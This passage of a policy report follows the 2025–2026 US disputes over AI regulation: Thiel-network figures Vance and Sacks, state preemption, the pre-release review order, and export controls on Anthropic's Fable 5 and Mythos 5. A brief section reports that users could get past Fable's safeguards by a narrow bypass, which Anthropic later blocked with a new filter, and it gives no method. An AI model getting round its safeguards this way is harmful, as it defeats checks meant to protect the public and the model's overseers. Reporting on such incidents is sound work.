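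The reporters wrote that the call prompted the administration's response. Officials asked Anthropic to delay giving more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House began to consider formal oversight of the most advanced models. Sacks played down the danger on his podcast. Two of the three Thiel associates most involved in AI policy therefore disagreed about how serious the problem was, which is evidence against the idea that Thiel's circle acts as one.

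Vance helped to start this debate, but the White House put Cairncross, the cyber director, in charge of the response. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI security, and a national security memorandum followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the two as signs of a more cautious approach. Ramkumar and colleagues describe Vance as an intermediary between the companies and the administration, but do not report what he wanted the order to contain. In 2025, when Sacks and others were pressing Congress to block state AI laws and some of Trump's populist allies were resisting, Vance had also carried messages between the two camps. He also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump set up in the autumn.

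### War, religion and the "Trojan horse"

Vance's other public doubts about AI in 2026 were moral. He told graduates of the Air Force Academy that human beings, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. His main worry about AI was how it would change warfare, according to Particle.news' *Vance*, and he referred in the speech to Pope Leo XIV's recent document on AI. If the Pentagon strictly required humans to make life-and-death decisions, the rule could constrain Anduril, in which Founders Fund has invested heavily.

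Thiel, by contrast, accused Pope Leo of inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, in remarks at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, CNN). This is the plainest public contrast between Thiel and Vance on AI, but Vance had used the pope's document to make a point about war, which did not amount to endorsing the regulation Thiel was attacking.

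In an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, published around the start of September, Vance said that what was happening at some AI companies had a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, he cited a burial ceremony for a retired AI model as an example, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He also said he would not be shocked if the Antichrist were already "walking among us".

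Thiel also lectures on the Antichrist, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In his 2025 lectures in San Francisco, he warned of someone who would take power by promising to protect people from technology. Vance was uneasy about the people who make and use the technology, but his examples were about how people treat chatbots, and it isn't clear what law they would support.

Two weeks later, Vance's remarks were much closer to what he had said in Paris. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that humanity could lose control of its future to AI. When reporters asked Vance about these concerns on 14 September, he said it was "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions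 AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not name the companies. Nor did he explain what they stood to gain from regulation, although he had done so in Paris.

Vance said the government should "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on the rules. He did not propose a law, but his answer left more room for one than Trump's earlier written statement that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

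### How independent is he?

Critics on the left think Vance's doubts about AI are for show. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls them a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trumpism. In *Behind Vance’s new pivot*, Norman (2026) sees his economic populism as groundwork for a rebranding, and her headline attributes the plan to the "Paypal Mafia". Coleman goes furthest, saying Thiel will pay whatever it takes to make Vance president. Thiel's past spending makes this plausible, but Coleman concedes that Thiel has made no public pledge.

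The best evidence for the critics comes from Vance. Asked about labour in 2026, well over a year after he promised workers a seat at the table, he said that he had looked at pro-union legislation but had "not pushed anything yet", in Newsquawk's paraphrase. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) also found it unclear how his ideas might become policy. Some conservatives have a similar complaint about the whole coalition. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues that Big Tech controls it and has taken advantage of social conservatives.

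Others take Vance's populism seriously. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, describes him as an "AI accelerationist who doesn't trust Silicon Valley" and finds his attitude remarkably consistent. The record mostly supports this. The "Trojan horse" remark repeats an argument from February 2025, and his hostility to Google is older still. On AI's effects on labour, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told The Atlantic that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan. A vice president also can't issue rules or introduce bills, so a lack of laws in Vance's name is weaker evidence against his sincerity than it would be if he were a senator.

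Vance's doubts about AI have had some effect on policy. His alarm over Mythos, which was about hacking, helped move the administration towards oversight, against Thiel's stated preference. He differs most from Thiel on wages, unions and monopoly, but so far he has only given speeches on those subjects. He probably means much of what he says about them, but hasn't yet been willing to use his political influence to act on it.

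A presidential campaign would put more pressure on Vance to choose. As finance chair of the Republican National Committee, he is in regular contact with the party's donors. Coleman, citing polls and prediction markets, reports that he leads the Republican field in most surveys, but that his lead over Rubio is shrinking and his odds have worsened since the midterms. Voters are wary of AI. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, released on the day of the midterms, in which 42% of registered voters rated limits on new data centres as very important or as their top issue. Thiel may also be a burden. Duran (2026), in *Antichrist, Hitler and JD Vance's 2028 problem*, argues that Thiel's provocations are not helping Vance, and singles out his remark to Döpfner that being evil is "maybe kind of good".

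## David Sacks and the disputes over AI rules in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks has known Thiel since Stanford, far longer than Vance has. He wrote for the Stanford Review, published *The Diversity Myth* with Thiel in 1995 and was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early days. He later founded companies, invested mostly through his own firm, Craft Ventures, and became a co-host of All-In, a popular podcast on technology and politics. Thiel was once his boss, but Sacks has long had his own money and audience, so he depends on Thiel much less than Vance did when he ran for the Senate.

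Sacks was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until late March 2026. He still co-chairs PCAST, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser who can reach the president directly.

### His investments

On 30 November 2025, the New York Times published an investigation headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends" (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*). Sacks took the White House job only on condition that he could keep working with Craft Ventures, according to SFist's (2025) summary of the investigation. The Times counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI (Law4Startups, *Sachs under scrutiny*). It also found that Sacks had made recommendations at odds with national security advice and that his media company had co-hosted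 an AI summit headlined by Trump (Fortune, 2025). The watchdog group Public Citizen called on him to resign (*David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*).

White House ethics waivers let Sacks legally work on AI policy despite his financial interests in the field. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were a sham and "like a presidential pardon in advance". The NPR story, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), confirmed from public documents that Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in companies tied to AI. He had sold some holdings, including those in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI.

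On his podcast, Sacks replied that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. That approval shows he followed the procedure, but Clark had complained that the procedure demanded too little. The Times's count, however, is a crude measure, because many software companies had some tie to AI by 2025 and the number of stakes doesn't show how much they were worth or which policy raised their value.

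Sacks's investments gave him financial reasons to want light regulation, and he had long believed in it, so he didn't need Thiel to persuade him.

### Preemption of state laws

Sacks wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating AI, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said this happened because people want AI but also want protection from abuse, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language in November to block enforcement of state laws.

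Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he objected to "50 discordant" state standards and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits, federal money and federal regulators.

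| What the order called for | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney general | 30 days |
| A published list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | 90 days |
| Conditions barring states on the list from some broadband money | Commerce secretary | 90 days |
| A statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules on AI output | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 90 days |
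| A proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list |
| A proposal for a law preempting state AI laws | Sacks and Kratsios | None |

Agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants that would bar a state from enforcing its AI law while it received the money. Officials had to consult Sacks at almost every stage. He and Kratsios could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on most data-centre matters or on how a state government buys and uses AI.

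Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent months lobbying for the measure. They argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry and help China. Steve Bannon, by then one of Sacks's main opponents on the right, lobbied against him at Mar-a-Lago. He told NPR that he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest, and that opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than AI did.

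Sacks got his order, but he still needed Congress. The White House published its legislative framework in 2026, and a competing proposal soon followed. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

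In 2025 the Senate had rejected a plain ban on state rules. Obernolte and Trahan instead offered a shorter ban in exchange for federal oversight, which Sacks had resisted while in office. Congress has still not passed a national standard. After the Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight.

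### Review before release

Sacks influenced the second dispute even though he had given up the czar's job before it began. After Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Vance and others in April, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release, Fortune (2026) reported.

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they supported it. Inside the government, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying the president was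 not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony when executives were already travelling to Washington for it. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him that day to object. Earlier in the week Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks told Trump the voluntary tests would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory.

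The callers were out of step with much of Trump's base. That week Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters favoured such testing. The institute has an interest in that result, but the letter shows that safety campaigners weren't the only people making the demand.

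Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a three-step review. First, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Finally, the developer and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out using any of these steps to create a compulsory licence.

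Many accounts call this a retreat. Basu writes that Trump watered down the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI development. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) identified two notable changes to the review. It was cut from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. The ban on compulsory licensing was therefore probably in the draft already, rather than added because of Sacks.

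Sacks's call is still the best-documented case of a member of the Thiel network asking Trump for something specific and largely getting it. He won a 12-day delay and a review one-third as long, but he didn't stop the review. Musk and Zuckerberg, who also have ties to Thiel, called too, but both were building frontier models and had their own reasons to call. Neither Kahn nor Basu reports any call from Thiel.

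The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Outsiders therefore can't check how voluntary the framework is in practice.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after ruling out compulsory licences, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Two days after the release, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards.

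*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on unnamed officials, describes what followed. On 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick then spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in three tense calls. Amodei argued that the trick was narrow and didn't disable the safeguards as a whole. The officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, and imposed the export controls the same day.

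Lutnick's letter ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, whether they were in the US or abroad. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone.

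Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. These are the company's own tests, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

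On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to important models and to warn them quickly about ways round the models' safeguards. DW reported that Lutnick cited commitments of this kind in his letter lifting the controls. The administration gained much of what a formal licensing system would have given it, without a new law.

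Lutnick and Bessent came out of the episode stronger, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, although Bessent and Cairncross had fallen out over who should lead. Axios named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person still pressing Sacks's agenda inside the White House. Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and Wiles, the best-known officials in the dispute, all come from outside the Thiel network, and they acted against a company that Founders Fund partly owns. Sacks had warned in May that voluntary tests would turn into licensing. Licensing eventually came through export law, which had not been part of the argument over the June order.

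#### "Worse than Biden"

The complaint that this was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed comes from a Politico report, but other outlets disagree about who made it. Constantin attributes it to executives at frontier AI companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising the same report, attributes it to Saif Khan, who is not a neutral source because he advised Biden's administration on technology. Both may be right. PYMNTS adds that companies were afraid to press the White House for fear of punishment, which would explain why few executives would make such a remark on the record.

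Biden's rules were published, so companies could read them and plan. Khan described Trump's approach as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" that had almost halted new releases. He said the government had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the experts it now needed. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) similarly criticized officials for shaping the industry case by case without spelling out any rules. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) added that foreign allies had lost access to a tool they could have used to defend their networks.

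Khan probably exaggerated when he spoke of a near-moratorium, since the controls on Anthropic ended within days of his remarks. His point about unpredictability is stronger, because the administration had promised in writing not to require licences and then in effect recalled a product.

### The autumn of 2026

By September Trump sounded like Sacks again. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had caused a stir in Washington with his warnings about AI, and the All-In hosts spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, interrupted a live interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump. Basu reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" and that the audience loudly approved.

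Trump's officials did not act as though the danger were a hoax. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the Commerce Department continued its voluntary reviews, which by October had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At the end of September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, and the White House backed a voluntary safety pact that leaves the companies largely to police themselves. Officials argue that securities law gives force to outside audits and reports to company boards, because a company that misleads its investors can face heavy penalties. But securities law protects investors, and a company could tell them the truth about a dangerous model and still release it.

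On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his new AI czar. The FTC chairman also heads it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), and Curi names Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, as another co-chair. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vance are members. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days for its work, until around the start of February 2027.

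Clayton has to reconcile two camps. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, fear that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write fixed rules on the assumption that knowledge will not advance. He suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

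A month later, on 6 November, just after the midterms, Trump replaced Wiles, the oversight camp's organiser, with Stephen Miller, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*. Trump described her departure as a move to a different role, according to Phillips (2026) in *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*. The Information called the gap she left in AI policy a "void". Clayton has since filled part of it by temporarily taking on the cyber office. Bessent remains on the task force, but he has lost an ally who saw the president every day, and it is too early to tell whether Miller will support him.

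### Other explanations for the policy

Trump's own views explain a good deal. In a July 2024 podcast episode, quoted at length in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz described a dinner with him. Horowitz said Trump told them that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a Chinese victory would make for a very bad world. Trump's platform already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, months before he gave Sacks a job, though The Week's *AI* credits the repeal to Sacks's advice. Trump's desire to win and his fear of AI could well explain why he deregulated in 2025 and then panicked over Mythos in 2026.

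Officials cite competition with China more often than any other reason, and they have used it to justify opposite decisions. Trump cited China when he refused to sign the testing order in May, and Lutnick cited it three weeks later when he cut off Fable and Mythos. Competition with China therefore can't explain why the government leaves companies alone in one case and shuts down their products in another. That choice seems to have depended on the latest scare and on who reached the president.

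A wider group of investors and executives had that access. Sacks and David Friedberg, two of All-In's four regular hosts, sit on PCAST with Andreessen and Huang. Kupor was a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz for years before he joined the government. Basu reports that Sacks has also approved of a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million that aimed to punish candidates who favour stricter rules. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump has always listened to a variety of opinions and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

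This group overlaps with Thiel's network through Sacks and Musk, but its money mostly came from elsewhere. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* (2025) estimates that technology executives and investors spent at least $764.5 million on politics from the 2024 campaign into 2025, and that Musk gave 46% of it. Thiel sat out the 2024 campaign. Nvidia, whose chips nearly every AI company buys, has its own commercial reasons to want fast AI development and open export markets.

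The investors did best when they needed only Trump's signature, as with the December order and the shorter review. They did worse in Congress, and they didn't prevent the export controls. They also failed to get one of their own into the czar's job in October. Chamath Palihapitiya, another All-In host, had been mentioned as a candidate, but Trump chose his intelligence director.
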